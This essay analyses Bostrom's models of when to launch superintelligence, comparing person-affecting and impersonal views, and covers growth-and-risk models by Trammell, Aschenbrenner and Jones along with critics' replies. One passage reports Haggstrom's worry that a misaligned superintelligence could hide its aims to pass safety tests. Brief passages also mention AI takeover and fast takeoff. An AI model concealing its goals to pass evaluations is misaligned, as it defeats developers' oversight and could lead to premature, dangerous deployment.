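Someone who cares only about people now alive cannot assume that safety comes before speed, because some of those people will die during the wait. Bostrom made this point in the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, which considers a person-affecting version of utilitarianism. On this view, human extinction is bad only because it makes past or present lives worse.

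On this view, how bad extinction would be depends on how much longer people now alive could otherwise expect to live. If none of them will survive to see humanity settle other stars, Bostrom estimated, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people (the world's population when he wrote), or 240 billion life-years. He put this on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would treat extinction as a very important problem, but might still do more good by working on one of the others.

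But Bostrom doubted that anyone could rule out much longer lives. He argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes below, say, 1 per cent. People who lived to use the resources of other stars might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Extra money soon stops making people much happier; Bill Gates, for example, does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. Extra healthy years may not lose their value in the same way. If so, even a 1 per cent chance of living that long is worth an enormous amount to each person now alive.

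A person-affecting utilitarian who accepts this wants humanity to survive and the people alive today to live long enough to benefit. She therefore has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they all die together.

The 2003 paper does not quantify this balance. Bostrom did so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which he also posted on the online forum LessWrong. The later paper covers only the person-affecting standpoint. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal standpoint as well, but left it for future work that "might never get done". He told a critic that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one voice in a "moral parliament" that divides influence among several moral theories.

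### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. The patient can expect to live only a few more months without the operation, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. She may die during surgery, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. Whether and when she should have the operation depends on how risky it is, how fast surgeons are improving and how long she can wait.

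In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

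(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life afterwards is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent. If the new medicine only increases people's remaining years from 40 to 60, and life is no better, the threshold is 33 per cent.

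Bostrom told a reader that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The exact number matters little, since a life expectancy of 400 years would still give a threshold of 90 per cent. Who gets the therapies matters more. One commenter asked why everyone lives longer in the calculation, when rich people or powerful countries might keep the therapies for themselves. If only one person in ten received them and everyone else lived as before, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold 77 per cent. If one in a hundred did, the threshold would be about 25 per cent.

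Other readers objected that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, the owners of a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model leaves out such outcomes, and including them would lower the threshold, because a sufficiently bad life is worse for a person than death.

The formula shows when life expectancy rises, but not whether a gamble is acceptable. In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version, he writes only that this "becomes plausible", which is easier to defend.

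### What a delay is worth to the living

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons improve. In the next version of the model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. It is worth waiting until another year's research would save fewer expected years of life than another year's deaths would cost. These are some of the best waits that Bostrom calculates:

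| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
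| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a misprint that a reader found by rebuilding the model.)

Waits are longest when risk is high and research progresses slowly. If research achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it works very fast, the wait is soon over.

At any given rate of progress, the right time to launch depends on the level of risk, not the date. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, that time comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Someone who ran the model again each year would find a lower risk each time, so the recommended delay would shrink to zero. One commenter had worried that the recommended delay would always be a few more years, and that the launch would never happen.

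A more serious problem is that the model overstates how many people die each year. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent. The real rate is lower because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. A short delay therefore causes about a third as many deaths as the model implies. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent and everything else unchanged, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about ten years, not eight months.

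Bostrom then adds three complications cumulatively. The waits below are his figures and assume that research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The thresholds follow from his assumptions.

| What the calculation includes | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait at 20% risk | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
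| Also a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also some aversion to risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The discount represents pure time preference. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The threshold falls so far because the longer expectancy is then worth less than twice the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. Using the 97 per cent figure means assuming that a year of life in the year 3000 matters to a person now as much as next year does.

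Better lives after launch strengthen the case for speed only up to a point, because people have to survive to live them. With a 3 per cent discount rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, it is best to wait while the risk is above roughly a third, even if life after launch would be infinitely better.

Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting. When only the length of life matters, impatient people should wait longer, because they care less about the distant centuries they stand to gain. But an impatient person also wants good things soon. If life after launch is twice as good and the risk is 50 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. (This is again for 10 per cent progress. At 1 per cent progress and 80 per cent risk, the higher rate still lengthens the wait.)

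Aversion to risk favours caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they lived twice as long or died immediately. Bostrom represents this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using a value from health economics. The aversion he assumes is mild, since someone with it would refuse the coin toss but accept the same bet once the chance of winning exceeded about 60 per cent. People who would still refuse at those odds should want longer delays than the table gives.

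### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The model so far assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the future into two phases. In the first, nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety researchers work on weaker systems and on theory. In the second, developers have an AGI-capable system and must decide when to deploy it. Researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that slows as the easier problems run out.

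In his scenarios, research in the second phase removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about the first four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five more years, and 2 per cent a year after that. A pause of 16 months would remove nearly half the risk. If AGI were available now, the best pause would be just under four months for a risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent.

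All three pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes progress slows down. Their lengths therefore reflect his assumptions, and he has no evidence about how quickly people would make a real AGI system safer. His general point does not depend on these lengths. If researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system, a month's pause is more useful after the system is finished than before.

Bostrom also considers shortening the first phase. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, that research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then, and that the risk today is 20 per cent. The best plan for people now alive would be to skip the ten years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10.5 per cent. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for the best length of time, just under four months, would lower the risk to about 8.3 per cent. For people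 now alive, that reduction of about two percentage points would not justify nine more years of ordinary deaths. An impersonal judge who expected humanity to last for a billion years would readily accept the delay.

Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His calculation assumes that hurrying makes AGI more dangerous only by leaving less time for research. A race could also make developers careless, which would weaken the case for a swift approach. Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, since this depends on technical difficulty and intense competition. He thinks small changes to the final pause probably matter more, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

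The pause should be shorter if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime, for example because near-AGI systems help people make biological weapons. With AGI available now and a 20 per cent risk, doubling the ordinary death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, developers can test the system and decide when to launch based on the results. In this version, they do not know at first which of seven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, the risk takes. They test the system each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, and the probability that it fails a test equals its actual risk at the time. They launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another,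 it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, but expected welfare rises in both scenarios.

These tests are crude, and Bostrom notes that they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They also work only if developers are willing to act on the results. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom raises a different difficulty in *Full speed ahead!*, in a criticism of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims, and he says evidence is growing that present systems are beginning to have this kind of awareness. A system that hid its aims would pass Bostrom's tests more often than its real risk warranted, so developers who followed Bostrom's rule would launch too soon.

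### Who has most to gain from haste

Life expectancy varies widely around the average. A woman of 85 will probably die during a ten-year delay, while her healthy grandson will probably live to see a safer launch. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose if a launch goes wrong. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

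This matters for prioritarians, who think a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that their view favours more speed than a simple sum of benefits does. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries. Poor countries' younger populations narrow this gap but do not close it, so he rejects the objection that poor people can more easily wait.

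Prioritarians also have to decide how age affects how badly off someone is. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the old have priority and speed matters more. If they are those who have lived the shortest time, the young have priority. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A child of 10 and a young man of 20 have a condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to Bostrom that the child has the stronger claim just for having lived less time. He finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives, which he thinks favours speed in rich countries and has an unclear effect in poor ones.

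The view most favourable to delay, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. On this view, the old would gain little from a launch except a better quality of life, while the young could lose the decades they have left before 70. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their remaining time, but it provides little evidence about whether a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as her ninetieth.

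People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Whether the standpoint deserves this much attention

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Bostrom's central assumption settles the answer and that the paper should have made this much clearer. He compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who wants to live and does not care how many others he kills. He also complained that Bostrom often fails to restate the assumption, as when he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future generations don't count.

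Bostrom asked how the assumption could be more prominent than in the title, which ends with the words "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so considering what matters to them is not the same as taking a person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were benefiting their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He added that philosophers commonly work out what follows from a theory without endorsing it, and that he did this for the impersonal standpoint in his own earlier papers. Habryka seems right about the wording of some sentences, but Bostrom is right that a conditional argument can be useful to people who reject its premise.

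Habryka also said that the same reasoning would have required every earlier generation to stake everything on a very slim chance of immortality. This is only partly true, because in the go/no-go model a chance of success below about 3 per cent is not worth taking. But if a medieval king believed that an alchemist had a one in ten chance of making everyone live for 1,400 years, and would otherwise kill them all, the model implies that he should have let the alchemist try, even though Bostrom's readers would then never have existed.

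Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a related criticism that even a person-affecting theorist could accept. He argued that a count of healthy years leaves out some of people's preferences, such as wanting the world not to end or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but he thought that AI might make the world easier to understand, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

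To test how much that wish would matter, another reader took Bostrom's simplest timing model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6. No case in Bostrom's table would then call for an immediate launch. This is a strong reason not to base policy on the shorter delays, since few parents would refuse a sacrifice of this size if it made their descendants' existence much more likely.

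Haggstrom goes further than these critics and accuses Bostrom of arguing for "AI accelerationism". He calls the paper's statement that it adopts only one perspective a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless recommendations by saying he was merely calculating. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if a catastrophe might happen before they publish the rest. He worries that people with real power over AI, including Amodei, will read the paper as a reason to hurry.

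Some of Bostrom's results fit the charge of accelerationism. He finds cases in which the living would benefit from reaching AGI sooner and, as Haggstrom says, cases in which they should launch immediately despite a 95 per cent risk. But the latter result comes from the simplest timing model, when research makes no progress. With a 3 per cent discount and no gain in the quality of life, the best choice in the same case is never to launch. Bostrom also recommends waiting for years when the risk is high and research is making steady progress, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

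Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Haggstrom thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but the comparison with surgery then leaves out the patient's consent, which is the main reason surgeons may take such risks.

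While some thought Bostrom had gone too far, one commenter wanted to give even more weight to the living. He argued that if more than 10²³ possible people each count, the billions who exist count for almost nothing, and he refused to take seriously any morality with that result. He saw a forced pause as a grave harm to people who would die without the medicine that AI could have produced. Others answered that delaying a cure withholds a benefit, much as a scientist does by retiring early. He replied that a government that blocks research is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. He admitted that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, but he would reject the argument from possible people even if the risk were higher than he believes.

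### A 97 per cent gamble and a 3 per cent certainty

Another commenter began with a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence arrives. On that reading, two very different deals are equal in the go/no-go model. In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 per cent of people certainly die and the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. With 8 billion people, each deal has an expected value of 336 billion life-years, slightly more than the 320 billion that people have left without superintelligence.

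Most people would find the second deal monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the first is worse, because 240 million people survive the second and can have descendants. The commenter concluded that if we would refuse the second deal, we should refuse the first too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that accepting a risk of up to 97 per cent would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include factors that this one omits, such as aversion to risk. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress. The second deal also leaves people extremely unequal, which some would mind even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

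The last of these replies gives an egalitarian a reason to prefer the first deal, in which everyone shares the same fate. The appeal to killing is weaker, since developers who launched a system they expected to kill everyone would be doing more than allowing progress. The commenter also noted that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of it each year, Bostrom's simplest timing model recommends launching when the risk is still 32 per cent. In the equivalent deal with certain deaths, about 2.5 billion people die so that the rest can live much longer. Someone who would refuse that deal even without considering later generations must think that something besides total life expectancy matters to people now alive.

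### Long life without superintelligence

Bostrom's argument for speed depends on superintelligence being the only way for most living people to escape death from old age. Several readers named alternatives, including ordinary longevity research, improvements in human intelligence, and cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If cryonics works, a person who dies during a delay may still have a chance of a long life, so the delay does less harm.

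Bostrom does consider cases in which people's risk of death falls before AGI is launched. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a launch would expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now, so a long delay for safety research would be well worth it. In another calculation, the ordinary death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI becomes available. If AGI were available now with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause would then lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3.

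One commenter objected that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In his main tables, the chance is in effect zero. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most people. He thought cryonics had a fair chance of already working, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He also suggested that AI might speed up longevity research before it becomes superintelligent, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. The objection still matters, especially for the young. Someone aged 20 has perhaps 60 years in which a breakthrough could arrive, so if she thinks one is likely, she should want a longer delay than Bostrom's tables suggest.

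The go/no-go formula also supports Katja Grace's point, from the reading group on *Superintelligence*, that the person-affecting standpoint favours caution once long life is within reach. If people could already expect another 1,000 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 29 per cent, assuming that superintelligence still offered 1,400 years of the same quality. Bostrom accepts this, writing that if people could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, the person-affecting perspective would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

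## When the impersonal standpoint favours faster development

An impersonal judge who puts safety ahead of speed should still want faster development if it makes humanity safer. Its effect on safety depends on the kind of danger humanity faces.

### Bostrom's lever

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a lever that changes the pace of large-scale development while individual lives go on at their usual speed. If someone pulls it back, many generations may pass between major inventions or political upheavals, while pushing it forward means each person lives through more of them. Bostrom asks which way an impersonal judge should want the lever to move.

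His answer depends on two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a society stays in a given condition. Asteroids and natural pandemics are state risks, and so is nuclear war for as long as rival states hold the weapons and answer to no higher authority. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, arises once, when a society passes from one condition to another. Faster development shortens humanity's exposure to state risks, but its effect on transition risks is less simple, just as, in Bostrom's example, running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

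Suppose that present conditions carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that a later stage of development would end this danger. If humanity takes 100 years to reach that stage, the chance of catastrophe before then is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If it takes 50 years, the chance is about 4.9 per cent. Faster development therefore reduces existential risk by more than four and a half percentage points, which by the *r* × *T* rule is worth far more than the benefit of simply arriving 50 years sooner.

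Now suppose that entering the safe stage is itself dangerous, and that a century of preparation would reduce that risk to 10 per cent. The slow route then gives humanity an 81.4 per cent chance of getting through both dangers. The fast route does better if its transition risk is below about 14.4 per cent. If preparation speeds up as much as technology does, the transition risk is still 10 per cent and the fast route is clearly safer. But some preparation may take a fixed number of years however fast technology moves, for instance if institutions learn only as people grow up and gain experience. The hurried transition might then be much more dangerous.

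Bostrom thinks state risk is fairly low at present. He believes an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely during a decade in which technology stayed as it is, and that the extra time might leave people much better prepared for later transitions. So he judges the pace of development mainly by how well it prepares humanity for the most dangerous steps.

### Faster computers and the Great Filter

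By this reasoning, Bostrom concludes that better computer hardware is, on balance, bad from the impersonal standpoint. It would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they were building. The first such system might also have so much spare computing power available that it improved extremely quickly (a fast takeoff), leaving people little time to respond or to limit the hardware it could reach. Small projects could compete more easily too, and he expects them to care less about safety. He sees one advantage in a fast takeoff, which is that a single decision-making body is more likely to end up in charge of the world, and he thinks this would make some later dangers easier to handle. He also grants that better hardware made the internet possible, but suspects that existing computers are good enough for most such purposes.

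*Superintelligence 27* reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei, one of them to the claim that existing computers are good enough. Amodei argues that people in the 1800s probably thought they had enough machines, and would have been wrong in ways they could not have predicted.

The other objection starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation that has spread through space. At least one step between a star's formation and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard. This step is called the Great Filter. It may be behind us, if life hardly ever begins. But far more civilisations would reach our stage if the filter were ahead, so on one way of reasoning from our own existence, it is more likely to be ahead.

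An AI system that seized control and spread across the galaxy would be just as visible as the people who built it, so a takeover of that kind is probably not the filter. Amodei infers that we should worry less about AI and more about dangers that come before it, including ones nobody has thought of. If he is right, Bostrom's estimate of present state risk is too low, and his case against faster hardware is weaker.

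Readers of the discussion offered two replies. The first is that an AI system might destroy its makers and never leave their planet, in which case the silence is not evidence about whether this happens. The second is that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the filter is behind us. The filter is also hard to use as an argument for speed, because civilisations presumably develop at different rates, and a filter that stops nearly all of them must stop the fast ones too. If the filter lies in some discovery that civilisations tend to make before AI, developing faster only brings that discovery closer. The objection is therefore a reason to be less confident that the present is safe, but only a weak reason to speed up development.

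### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The lever affects every technology at once, which real policies rarely do. Bostrom therefore recommends differential technological development: delaying dangerous technologies and hastening those that protect us. He assumes that if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. If he is right, a government can't block a technology for ever, but it may still affect what else exists when the technology arrives.

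The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Suppose that advanced bioweapons would carry a 5 per cent existential risk and superintelligence a 10 per cent risk, and that a safe superintelligence could protect everyone from bioweapons. Humanity then faces a combined risk of 14.5 per cent if the weapons come first, but only 10 per cent if superintelligence does. In that case the impersonal standpoint favours developing superintelligence sooner, unless doing so would raise its risk above 14.5 per cent.

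Governments may be able to change the order by only a few years. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann seems to have thought such a change was feasible, and a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

### Why faster growth can lower total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a formal model to argue for faster development. Their hazard rate, δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time. They first assume that this rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, and the probability of long-term survival is *e*⁻ˣ.

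Technology that keeps advancing passes through each level once, so we can also find *X* by multiplying the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there. Faster growth shortens that time. For example, a world might have to pass through two stages before it becomes safe, the first with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and the second with a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent. At normal speed, each stage lasts 50 years.

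| Years from now | Yearly risk at normal speed | Yearly risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 26 to 50 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 51 to 100 | 0.3% | none |
| After 100 | none | none |
| **Chance of survival** | **82%** | **90%** |

Doubling the speed makes years 26 to 50 three times as dangerous, and people living through them might well blame faster growth, but it halves cumulative risk over the whole period. The extra danger comes early and the reduction in risk comes later. Concern for the distant future therefore favours speed in this case, while, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) remark in slides for an economics conference, concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

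The example assumes that a safe stage exists. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, so a temporary burst of growth makes no difference to whether it happens. Permanent stagnation at any risky level also eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

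The argument also assumes that everything speeds up together. In an extreme example of preparation failing to keep pace, protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable, and the hazard rate is *A* divided by (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)⁰·⁵, humanity may survive. If it grows like (1 + *t*)¹·⁵, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

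### Why richer societies buy more safety

Technology may have made the world more dangerous so far, and the first model gives no reason to expect that to change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Let *x* be the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest pays for protection such as pandemic detection, or is income that people forgo because the government bans a risky technology. The hazard rate becomes

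δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger and β how well sacrifices reduce it. They assume that β is greater than both α and 1. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep their old level of consumption and devote all the new capacity to safety, *x* halves and the hazard rate falls by half. Growth can therefore pay for its own safety, provided that people want to buy it.

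People want more safety as they get richer, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. They also have more to lose in a catastrophe, because their lives are better. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner makes no sacrifices for safety while people are poor and accepts each risky technology as it comes. Later she gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe first rises and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the curve that some economists draw for pollution as countries develop.

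Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1.5, the figure in the simulation, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of another pound to her by about 65 per cent. In the model, humanity has a chance of long-term survival only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the planner never spends enough on safety to prevent catastrophe.

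The simulation starts in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and keeps rising for about 25 years before it falls. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the yearly risk to about 0.12 per cent, but because humanity would skip a decade of danger, its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are illustrative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the timing of the peak for clarity and took the present risk from an often-cited figure by the climate economist Nicholas Stern.

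Their planner discounts the future at 2 per cent a year in the simulation, so she is not an impersonal judge. The argument also works with other rates. Making the world richer affects her safety policy in much the same way as making her more patient. An impersonal judge can therefore welcome growth even if governments care little about distant generations, as long as those governments spend more on protection when they can afford it.

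The argument's weak point is its assumption that governments choose the policy that is best by their own standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy falls far short of what would be best even under ordinary discounting. AI might make this failure permanent. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), safety measures may never be adopted if an AI system's values become locked in before people realise that growth is increasing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure would reverse their conclusion. They also say that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes the world safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

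### When development itself is the danger

So far the danger has come from having a technology. It may also come from developing one, as when a laboratory works with a new virus or a company switches on an AI system whose effects are immediate and unknown. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on how much new technology people introduce each year, written *Ȧ*:

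δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *Ȧ*^ζ × *x*^β

The exponent ζ determines whether running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running one after the other. If development goes twice as fast under the same policy, the yearly hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ but lasts half as long. When ζ is 1, these effects cancel, and speed changes only when each danger arrives. When ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises cumulative risk by about 41 per cent. When ζ is below 1, going faster is still safer. If all the risk comes from development, however, the safest course is to stop completely, whereas stopping was fatal when the risk came from existing technology.

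Faster development is safer in more cases when a planner responds to the danger. Before she gives up any consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is less than 1. Once she has begun to do so, the limit rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5.

The limit is higher partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects people from every laboratory in the area, so it costs less to run the experiments at the same time and monitor for a shorter period. This doesn't save money on protective equipment, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overstates this effect, and they conclude only that faster development may raise or lower transition risk.

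Bostrom treats superintelligence mainly as a transition risk, so the strongest results in *Existential Risk and Growth* do not settle how fast to build it. In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They say faster development brings no conflict between consumption and survival until growth exceeds that rate. The question for AI is whether the world is above or below it.

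### How much extinction risk growth could justify

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Chad Jones (2024) studies that conflict by asking when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the simple version of his model (presented in a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer but carries some chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility people get from consumption.

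The planner should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. If AI adds *g* to growth and δ to the yearly risk of extinction, she should continue until a year of life is worth *g*/δ times a year's consumption. With numbers like those in Jones's illustrations, *g* is 10 per cent, δ is 1 per cent, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. She would then stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

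How soon that happens depends on γ:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

The technology is the same in both rows. With γ at 2, people soon have most of what consumption can give them, so even great wealth cannot compensate for much risk. Longer lives can compensate for more, and Bostrom notes in his summary of the paper that Jones's planner tolerates far more risk if AI also lowers ordinary death rates.

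Jones's planner is a utilitarian, and *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, an online discussion of the paper, treats her as a total utilitarian. She can accept a one in three chance of extinction, whereas *Astronomical Waste*, also taking an impartial view, would delay progress by ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Her choice doesn't depend on the number of people in the simple model. Extinction would deprive all of them of life and AI would enrich all of them, so counting a million times as many people increases the loss and the gain in the same proportion.

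The two arguments rest on different assumptions about what happens without the risky technology. In *Astronomical Waste*, humanity still gets rich, but later. In Jones's simple model, consumption stays at the same level permanently if people stop using AI. An impersonal judge who thinks that growth would continue without AI, or that a pause would make AI safer, should accept much less risk than the table suggests. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's paper adds both possibilities. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had prevented it from finding the best pause length, and that with the error corrected, pausing is the best choice in some of those cases.

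### Whether progress brings forward the end

Most of these arguments assume that getting to a better world sooner is good, other things being equal. The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that this depends on how human history ends. He imagines a burst of progress that leaves science, the economy, institutions and moral attitudes one year ahead of where they would have been. If life keeps improving, this makes people in almost every later year better off.

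But humanity will not last for ever. If its end comes on a fixed date, moving ahead by a year means skipping a year at today's quality of life and gaining one at the final quality, which could be much higher. If the end comes at a fixed stage of development, it also arrives a year earlier, so humanity skips a year like the present one and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

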